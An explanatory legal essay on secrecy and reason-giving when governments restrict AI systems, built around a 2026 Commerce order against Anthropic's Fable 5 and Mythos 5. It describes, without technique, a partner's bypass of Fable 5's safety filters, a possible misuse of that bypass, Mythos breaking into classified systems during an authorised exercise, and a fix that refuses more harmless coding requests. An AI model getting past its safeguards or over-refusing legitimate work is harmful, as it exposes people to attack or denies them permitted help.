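# Secrecy and reason-giving in emergency government actions against AI systems

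## What counts as an emergency action against an AI system, and what due process asks

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its language models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), an analysis from the same month, infers which statute the order was based on. The order is an emergency restriction, meaning a government act that immediately limits an AI system or its maker, before the usual procedure is complete. In the usual procedure, an agency tells the affected party what it plans to do and why, hears the response, decides, and leaves a written explanation that a judge can check. An agency that is in a hurry or has classified evidence will want to skip or postpone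 some of these steps. Courts have decided very few cases about AI, so most of the law on how much an agency may skip comes from older disputes over disability benefits, airbags, utility shares and terrorism lists, and from recent ones over Chinese drones.

A state can act against an AI system in several ways. The bluntest is to stop a model's release or use outright. It can also bar only some users, as export controls do. The Commerce Department often starts with an is-informed letter, a private notice that a company now needs an export licence for a stated transaction. It has sent these letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips to China. A state can bar the maker from government contracts through a designation, a formal finding that puts it in a restricted class. Sanctions go further and freeze all dealings with the company. To get data, the FBI can issue a national security letter,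 a demand for customer records that doesn't need a judge's approval and usually comes with a ban on disclosing it. Officials can also make an informal request and rely on the company's wish to stay on good terms.

These categories overlap. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, which extended a contract ban into something close to a freeze. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this. Three days before the ban, he had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply its models on his terms. Still, the form of a restriction matters to anyone challenging it. A court can review a formal order but may not be able to review an informal request. A contract ban also changes a company's legal position, which matters a good deal under the Constitution.

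### Who gets to know the reasons

Officials can give reasons to the company, a court, the legislature or the public, and can withhold them from one while telling another. The drone maker DJI has experienced several of these combinations. The Pentagon must send Congress a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" and publish the unclassified part. The D.C. Circuit's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) recounts that the January 2025 list gave the public DJI's name but no rationale. DJI itself received a report with one section blacked out except for the heading. The judges could receive the full report *ex parte* and *in camera*, meaning privately and without DJI seeing it. A 2024 amendment requires the Pentagon to publish a justification for each company, and the June 2026 list included a public paragraph on DJI.

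Different audiences need the government's reasons for different purposes. The company can catch errors, because it usually knows its system better than the official does. Anthropic responded to the June order by saying that the weaknesses at issue were minor and that other companies' models shared them, the sort of factual dispute an early exchange might settle. If the official is right, the company needs the details to fix the problem. A court needs reasons to review the action at all, and to detect pretext, a stated ground that hides a different motive. The legislature can notice a pattern and change the law. Other developers want to know whether they will face similar action. Just Security suggested that Commerce publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it and the likelihood that other models share it, which would also end speculation about why Commerce had singled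 out Anthropic.

Reasons may do some good even when almost nobody reads them. In *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), the law professor Ashley Deeks asks which benefits of public reasons (better decisions, less abuse, closer fidelity to legal standards) remain when officials cannot publish them. The executive gives secret reasons to courts and congressional committees, and also to others within the executive branch. Deeks calls the resulting check "modest yet achievable", which seems about right. An official who has to write the case down for a sceptical colleague will notice some of its weaknesses. But the colleague has the same employer and may want the same result, which is a reason to care about the outside audiences. Deeks has argued separately that classified briefings to Congress also help a policy's legitimacy.

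The government has two interests on the other side, secrecy and speed, which are easy to confuse. Secrecy protects sources, such as the informants and intercepts behind a finding. With an AI system, it may also keep others from exploiting a vulnerability, since an official who publicly explains how someone got past a model's safeguards teaches everyone else the method. Speed shortens the time in which harm can occur. In a 1974 case, the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without warning, partly because an owner with notice could have sailed it away.

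Once a restriction is in force, the need for speed no longer justifies withholding reasons. The need for secrecy can last longer, since a source can stay sensitive for years, though a vulnerability is sensitive only until somebody fixes it. A vulnerability is also a poor reason to withhold an explanation from the developer, who is best placed to fix it.

Secrecy about the law needs a separate defence from secrecy about the facts, because naming the statute behind an order will seldom expose an informant. *Secret Law* (2018), a Georgetown Law Journal article, describes a legal system that leaves the executive enormous discretion to keep law secret. It describes this secrecy as serving real security purposes but harming democratic accountability, individual liberty and the separation of powers.

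### Due process and the Mathews test

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving a person, including a corporation, of liberty or property without due process of law. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, applied this rule to a company on the same Pentagon list as DJI. The judges first asked whether the government had taken away a protected interest, and then how much process it owed.

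Many claims fail at that threshold. Bad publicity from the government is not enough on its own, but it is enough when the government also changes the target's legal position, which lawyers call stigma-plus. The idea goes back to a 1971 case in which a police chief posted notices in liquor outlets forbidding sales to a named woman. The disgrace and the ban together entitled her to notice and a hearing. A company can also qualify by showing that the stigma is severe enough to broadly shut it out of its trade.

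Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and DJI had both lost their eligibility for defence contracts, but the same judge issued opposite rulings four days apart on whether the government owed them due process. Hesai argued from the contract ban and won. DJI mentioned the ban but rested its claim on exclusion from its trade, a weak argument for a firm that by its own account still led the market. The court held that DJI had forfeited the argument from the ban and that the government owed it no process. Anyone answering a designation should expressly plead the change in legal status.

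In the D.C. Circuit, a party with a protected interest is by default entitled to notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond, at least in writing, before the decision becomes final. The Pentagon said that its list served national security, but the court said that this alone did not justify delaying notice, and that officials must show in a "particularized" way what harm earlier notice would do.

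For the general question of how much process is due, courts turn to the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A judge weighs three things:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, and the probable value of further safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and effort that further safeguards would cost.

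Eldridge had drawn disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended. The agency gave its reasons and invited him to send more evidence. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence to decide. It stopped the payments. Eldridge sued, claiming a right to a full evidentiary hearing before the cutoff.

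Eldridge lost on all three factors. His interest was weaker than a welfare recipient's, because disability benefits are not based on financial need and a claimant who wins later gets full back pay. The risk of error was fairly low, since these decisions depend on doctors' written reports. And a hearing for everyone who asked would have cost more than it was worth.

*Mathews* excused the government from holding a trial-like hearing before it acted, but not from notifying the person and hearing their reply first. Before Eldridge lost any money, he had notice, reasons, access to the evidence through a representative and a chance to reply.

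Suppose an agency tells an AI developer to withdraw a model overnight. The developer's interest is in one way stronger than Eldridge's, because he could receive back pay if he won and the developer probably could not recover its losses. Donohue (2026) notes in *The National Security Administrative State* that Congress waived the government's immunity under the Administrative Procedure Act only for non-monetary suits. A developer who wins such a suit therefore gets the order lifted but does not recover the lost revenue. The risk of error may also be higher if the agency is relying on a second-hand report of a technical flaw. The third factor, the government's interest, weighs heavily in favor of acting immediately if somebody is exploiting the flaw that night. *Mathews* gives no formula for weighing these factors, but it makes it hard for an agency to justify refusing safeguards that impose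 little burden, such as a telephone call and a few hours to respond.

### Reasons given at the time

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how US agencies make decisions and how courts review them, also requires agencies to give reasons, and this requirement does not depend on stigma-plus. DJI lost on due process but won part of its appeal under the APA.

A court judges an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave, and those grounds must be clear enough to understand. Government lawyers cannot supply better ones afterwards, but the agency can go back and decide again. This rule on timing comes from a dispute over shares in a water company. Its managers had bought preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering the company's reorganisation, and the Commission refused to let them convert it into stock of the new company as other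 holders could. The Commission relied on principles of fairness that it took from earlier court decisions. In *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal and held that the order could not stand, even though the Commission might have made findings that justified it. The Commission then reached the same result based on its own experience with reorganisations, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947.

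*State Farm* (1983) is the main source of the rules on what an agency's reasons must contain. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down the federal car-safety agency's withdrawal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts, because the agency had not adequately justified or explained it. Under the test in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026), a decision is arbitrary and capricious if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or gave one too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view.

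Neither case requires the agency to publish its reasons. The trial judge in DJI's suit upheld the blacked-out finding that DJI contributes to China's defence industry without reading the classified version of the report. He relied on the government's briefs and other parts of the report. The D.C. Circuit called this a plain breach of *Chenery*, because the hidden rationale might have had nothing to do with the facts in the briefs. It sent the case back so that the trial judge could read the secret pages and consider whether DJI or its lawyers should have some access to them. It seems that an agency can satisfy *Chenery* with reasons that the company and the public never see, provided that it wrote them down when it decided and that a judge reads them.

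The APA lets an agency make a rule without advance notice or public comment when the rule involves a "military or foreign affairs function", in the words of the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*. A similar exception covers the formal procedure for deciding individual cases. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio tried to widen the foreign affairs exception greatly by determining that it covers every federal effort to control the movement of goods, data and technology across US borders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Declares Immigration Regulations Exempt From Public Notice* (2025). A critique in Lawfare, a national security law site, found this inconsistent with how judges read the exception, and a trade lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) imagined a judge responding,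 "It's my call." The dispute may not matter much for export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act, the likely basis of the June order, has its own exemption from the APA.

Good cause is the other general exception. It lets an agency skip notice and comment where they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, but the agency must still put that finding and a brief statement of reasons into the rule (Congressional Research Service, 2016). Both exceptions concern what happens before a decision, and neither by itself removes a court's power to strike the decision down afterwards as arbitrary.

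Who signs the order can matter more than either exception. The President is not an agency, so courts cannot review presidential decisions under the APA, although they can still review them under the Constitution. Donohue adds that lower courts limit this rule to cases where the President has final legal responsibility for the last step that affects the parties, so an agency's own follow-up order can still face APA review. Pierce also worries about the core of the doctrine. He supports *State Farm* but thinks a textualist Supreme Court could make a good case for cutting it back to something like a 1935 decision, in which the Court upheld an agency's action because its lawyer offered a plausible theory. As of 2025, the Court was still applying the stronger version.

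### How far judges defer

Deference is the weight a judge gives to the government's judgement, which can be enough to uphold a finding the judge would not have made. The Supreme Court's classic statements of it in national security cases are sweeping. In 1948 the Court thought it intolerable that judges "without the relevant information" should overturn presidential action based on secret intelligence, and in 1981 it described national security matters as "rarely proper subjects for judicial intervention". The 1948 argument is weaker when the judge can read the classified file. Donohue, who quotes both passages, finds that courts have become less willing to defer in this field and have narrowed the foreign affairs exception.

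Judges defer most readily to the government's reading of the evidence. The Pentagon's unclassified evidence that DJI was receiving Chinese state aid was a news article, which reported that the company was one of 1,636 recognised technology centres and that such centres enjoy subsidies and tax breaks. DJI objected that this showed only that it was eligible for aid, not that it had received any, but the court let the Pentagon's inference stand. In the same opinion, the court gave the Pentagon no latitude on the missing explanation.

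In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), decided two weeks later in the Northern District of California, the government argued that predicting supply-chain risk fell within the Pentagon's special expertise and asked for the most deferential review. The judge accepted that national security carries great weight but ruled for Anthropic, finding no articulable basis for suspecting that the company would sabotage its own models.

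## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the general public, with filters that redirect risky requests about hacking and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme in which companies and institutions use it to find and fix software flaws.

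In April, Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to a dozen launch partners, warning that its skill at finding vulnerabilities made it too risky to distribute widely. Less than three months later, Anthropic released a public version, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that day. An official could reasonably ask what had changed, and Anthropic pointed to its filters. It says it doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch, and that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking them. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

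Any such approval would have been informal. An executive order of 2 June had provided only for voluntary testing before release, so there was no licence to grant or revoke. The government had no settled procedure for taking a model off the market.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in its first days and found a way past some of its filters. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the finding with White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading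 developer's models, but the order that followed covered only Anthropic's.

On Friday officials told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic says the company had 90 minutes to do so, and that no official had previously described the model to it as a national security threat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued over several calls that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary.

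The letter restricted only foreign nationals' access, including that of foreign nationals living in the United States or working at Anthropic. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had to close the models to everyone, and both were offline by 10 pm. Lutnick seems to have expected this. The journalist Amrith Ramkumar, in a post listed on Backlist, reported that Amodei told Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out," and that Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

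### What Lutnick wrote and what he left out

Lutnick required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for a licence before making either model available "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience. These details come from a Bloomberg report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

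Lutnick cited two legal provisions in the is-informed letter. One regulates exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology.

Press reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which had also seen a copy of the letter, reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models or obtain them by diversion. Both descriptions are fair, because Lutnick stated the conclusion that the regulation calls for but none of the facts that would support it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.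 Anthropic had to infer from its phone calls that the Amazon finding was behind the order. The press accounts of the letter mention no condition that Anthropic could meet to have the restriction lifted.

Commerce did not publish the letter, and its spokesperson declined to comment on it. The public first heard of the order from Anthropic's announcement and from an unnamed official on the Friday night. Reuters described the stated risk on Monday 15 June, and Bloomberg published the letter's text the next day. On that Monday, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein correctly guessed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Commerce had used an is-informed letter, but he had to rely on Anthropic's description of what it covered. For four days, nobody outside the government, the company and a few newsrooms could check which law the government was applying to a product it had just removed from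 the world market. Protecting the secrets at stake did not require withholding the legal basis, since the regulation that Lutnick cited is public.

### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration and was formerly its AI czar, gave the fullest public statement of the government's side in a post on X on Saturday 13 June. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks also said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the bypass. Sacks said the bypass was serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable, and accused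 Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Senior White House officials gave Politico a similar account, calling the order a last resort after hours of asking (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*).

Anthropic had given its own version the night before in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that the government had given it "only" verbal evidence of a potential, narrow bypass. It said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It added that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding but did not deny that the government should be able to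 block unsafe models. Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay that same week, with third-party testing and protection against political favouritism.

The two accounts agree that a bypass existed, that officials raised it with Anthropic on the Friday, and that the company did not withdraw Fable 5 when they asked. A 90-minute deadline and several hours of argument could both have happened that afternoon. The accounts differ mainly on how dangerous the bypass was.

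Most of the published evidence on that question supports Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026), Anthropic says it reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon, and that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook who had talked to technical staff involved in the dispute, also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen a copy of the findings, wrote that they concerned defensive work.

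Anthropic is an interested party, and Stamos was organising a campaign against the order, but the government has not published any test of its own, so there is little to compare with theirs. The government's best argument came from an official who told Axios that no other model on the market matched the capability of Mythos. If that is right, a comparison with weaker models shows only how harmful the demonstration was, not whether the same technique, pushed further, would have unlocked abilities that those models lack. Anthropic later reported that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but nobody could be sure of that on the Friday afternoon. A cautious official might well have wanted the model offline over the weekend for checks, though it is harder to explain why this took eighteen days.

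### Grounds that surfaced only in the press

The bypass also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. It was a way around Fable 5's filters, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5 with fewer filters, to partners it had chosen. Other concerns probably explain that part of the order.

One reported issue was who the Glasswing partners were. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organisations it planned to add to Glasswing, and had then disclosed that about 50 more already had access. The administration believed that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises the story and cautions that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware. SK Telecom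 says there is no basis for linking it with China. Anthropic cut off the company's access as soon as the White House asked, days before the order. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported suspicions that a China-linked group had already used the bypass, but it could not establish what evidence the government had for this. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised the matter with the company.

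Finally, the government may have been worried about its own computers. On 11 June, the day before the order, Senator Mark Warner described a conversation with the head of the NSA. By his account, which TechSpot relays from The Economist, Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. On the night of the order, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

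Each of these grounds calls for a different remedy.

| Ground | Who gave it, and when | What would have met it |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass of Fable 5's filters | Officials to Anthropic by phone, 12 June; Sacks in public, 13 June | A better filter |
| Diversion to foreign military intelligence | Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, 12 June; Reuters reported it on 15 June | Checks on who gets access |
| Government systems not yet hardened | Unnamed official to Axios, 12 June | Work by the government itself |
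| Use of the bypass by a China-linked group | Unnamed sources to Semafor, 13 June | Tracing and closing the accounts |
| Access for a Korean telecoms company | Washington Post report, by 18 June | Anthropic had already ended it |

A company facing this list cannot tell whether to retrain a filter, vet its customers or wait. Sacks wrote that "the ball is in Anthropic's court", but by the official's account to Axios, the next step was at least partly up to the government.

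### Eighteen days without the models

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them had had it for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it. But Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. About 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June. One customer, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on 23 June.

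Allied politicians reacted more to the precedent than to the loss itself. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* contrasts the order with a memorandum issued a week earlier, in which the administration insisted that no company should be able to switch off an AI system on which US forces depend. The order made Anthropic do something similar to allied governments.

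Foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff lost access to the company's models for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that such a ban could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Security researchers objected most loudly. Stamos's open letter, dated 14 June, had more than 80 signatures in the first reports, more than 120 by the time of PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*, and nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories asked the government to lift the restrictions and commit to a new process for assessing AI risk. Stockopedia's *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* quotes their complaint that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Defenders look for vulnerabilities with the same techniques as attackers. If a developer can lose its product because a model finds flaws,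 it has a reason to remove that ability. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes a wider fear that the government was making unwritten rules for security research.

Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, blamed the order on the "ridiculous fear mongering" of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, also said Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls, but he called the order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI.

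Congress got involved on 18 June, when four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) is the text of their letter. Six days after the order, Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu were still relying on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts. They put twelve questions, some of them about legal authority, and these were the main ones about facts and procedure:

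- What was the factual basis for finding an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, and who carried out the technical evaluations?
- Do other public models have the same capability, and has the department tested them against the same standard?
- When did any official first raise the concern with the developer, and did the developer get the facts and a chance to fix the problem?
- What would lead the department to lift the restriction, and who decides?

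They asked for answers by 26 June and offered to hold a classified roundtable if necessary, so the need to protect classified information was not a reason to leave the questions unanswered. The questions would also be a decent checklist for the file an official should assemble before signing such an order. An official with that file could have answered most of them the same day.

### Partial permission, then withdrawal

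Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington on the first weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible for any current model. Later Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials while Amodei stayed in the background. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks who said this reduced friction.

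The government first eased the order on 26 June, the day by which the House members had wanted answers. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) broke the news. In a second letter, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted.

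This letter gave slightly more explanation than the first. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that he had found appropriate safeguards in place. He also mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards, but did not elaborate. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Neither Axios nor Bloomberg, which had also seen the letter, could work out how Anthropic had met the government's concerns. A Commerce spokesman, Benno Kass, said only that the department had worked diligently to protect American leadership in AI and American security.

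Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on Tuesday 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. Anthropic and the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* both give this date. Lutnick posted on X that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. When Anthropic announced the return, it was still negotiating Mythos 5 access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

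The technical change was modest. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens users' requests and the model's output, to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and to some degree she was right, although Anthropic has not published how many more requests it now refuses.

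Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's experts thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted its order. It would help to know whether anyone showed those experts the Amazon report before Lutnick signed the order. The House members sought this information when they asked who did the technical evaluations.

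The larger changes were in Anthropic's relations with the government, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the order's withdrawal to them. Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier and wider access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before release. It also promised to report serious bypasses quickly and to give government testers staff and computing power. Some of this builds on nearly two years of existing cooperation. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The draft scores how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

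A defender of the order can accurately say that the government acted within a day of hearing about the flaw, got a fix and firmer promises of cooperation, and lifted the restriction in under three weeks. A critic would reply, also accurately, that the government got these concessions by keeping a product off the market without ever taking a definite position on what was wrong with it.

### What stated reasons would have altered

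Secrecy toward Anthropic protected very little, because Amazon had already sent the company its finding and officials had described their concern by phone. Anthropic still lacked confirmation that this was the basis for the order and some idea of what would count as a fix, which the letter could have provided in two more sentences.

Written reasons might not have changed the first night's outcome, since officials had already heard and rejected the argument that other models could do the same things. But to write them, officials would have had to explain why abilities also available from GPT-5.5 justified shutting down Fable 5 worldwide. Perhaps Lutnick had a good answer, such as a fear that the bypass could do more than the demonstration showed. If he had written that down, Anthropic could have spent the weekend testing it, and the two sides would have had a result to discuss.

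Written reasons would probably also have narrowed the order. The risk of diversion to Chinese or Russian military intelligence does not obviously justify denying access to a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's offices, and Lutnick restored access for the company's foreign staff two weeks later. Concern about Fable 5's filters does not justify restricting Mythos 5. If "That's the point" is an accurate quotation, the aim was to take the models away from everybody, and the rule about foreigners was a way to do that under export law. Written reasons stating that aim would have made the choice public, along with the question of whether Commerce has the power to recall a model.

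Silence also hurt the government. Secretary Hegseth, whose department was already in court with Anthropic over the supply-chain designation, publicly celebrated the order as vindication of his decision to throw the company out. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about security. A short written finding dated 12 June would have been the best evidence that Sacks was right. Sacks's post the next day was weaker evidence because he wrote it after the backlash had begun.

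Other developers also needed to know the reasons for the order. The only standard they got was an unnamed official's remark that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that companies would become less open with the government about their models. An unwritten standard makes that problem worse, because a developer cannot tell which disclosure will get its product pulled.

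There were legitimate reasons to keep the bypass technique and Amazon's identity secret, but a public statement can describe a bypass's effect without explaining how it works. Within two days the press had named Amazon, and one of its engineers described colleagues joking that the company had "snitched". Firms that expect such treatment may not report flaws they find in a partner's product. A statement can refer to such a source without naming it, as Sacks did with the phrase "trusted partner".

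Intelligence about a China-linked group is the hardest case, because disclosing it could show the group what American agencies can see. But it was also the information Anthropic could have used best. The company keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days so that it can investigate bypasses, and it might have found the group's accounts in its own logs. Officials could have told one or two people at the company with security clearances, if there were any.

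The strongest reason for secrecy was to protect the government's own networks. Announcing that a model must be withheld until classified systems are safer would reveal to adversaries that those systems are still vulnerable. Lutnick left the vulnerability out of his letter, as far as the published accounts show, but the unnamed official disclosed it to Axios on the first night.

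## Checking that the government has the power it claims

Lutnick could lawfully issue the June order only if some law gave him the power, however good his reasons were. Lawyers call an act ultra vires if it exceeds the legal powers of the body that took it. To check whether an order is ultra vires, a company can find the provision the official relied on, read its limits, and compare them with what the official did. The limits may concern who can act, against whom, for what purpose or after what procedure. Statutes and regulations are public, so a company can do this without seeing secret evidence, as long as the government has said which provision it is using.

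In February 2026 the Supreme Court checked whether a statute gave the President an emergency power he claimed. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that also underlies most US sanctions. To use the Act, a President must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes mainly from abroad. He may then take the actions the Act lists, one of which is to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and the government read those two words as allowing him to set tariffs on any product, at any rate, for any length of time.

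In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize the President to impose tariffs. The Act uses nine verbs to describe what the President may do, and none of them refers to tariffs or duties. When Congress delegates tariff power in other statutes, it does so clearly and with careful limits. The Act's power to "regulate" covers exports as well as imports, so if it allowed taxes on imports it would also allow taxes on exports, which the Constitution forbids. The justices did not have to decide whether the emergencies were real. A judge who hesitates to question an official's view of a threat can still ask whether the statute covers the response.

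Chief Justice Roberts went further and relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a court expects clear words from Congress before it reads a statute as granting a power of vast economic and political importance. The government asked for an exception for emergency statutes, and he refused, quoting a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only two justices joined that part of his opinion. Three others thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. A developer can cite the doctrine against an emergency restriction, but it can't count on five votes for it. Export controls are also harder to challenge than tariffs, because Congress has plainly given the Commerce Department power over exports and the dispute is about what counts as an export.

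### Three ways to bring the claim

A challenger's choice of court can decide the case. In the U.S. Supreme Court tariff case, two small businesses were right about the law, but the justices ordered their suit dismissed because only the Court of International Trade could hear it. Five other businesses and twelve states had sued in that court, and they won.

Challengers can contest the authority of most federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Section 706(2)(C) requires courts to set aside agency action that exceeds the agency's statutory authority. Section 558(b) bars agencies from imposing a sanction or issuing an order except within the jurisdiction Congress gave them and as the law authorises. The APA defines a sanction broadly enough to include a simple prohibition, so section 558(b) is useful when an agency has improvised a penalty, since the challenger only has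 to show that nothing authorises it.

In an APA case, judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Under the *Chevron* rule of 1984, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024), because section 706 of the APA tells the reviewing court to decide all relevant questions of law. Congress can still give an agency discretion, and judges can still consider the agency's experience.

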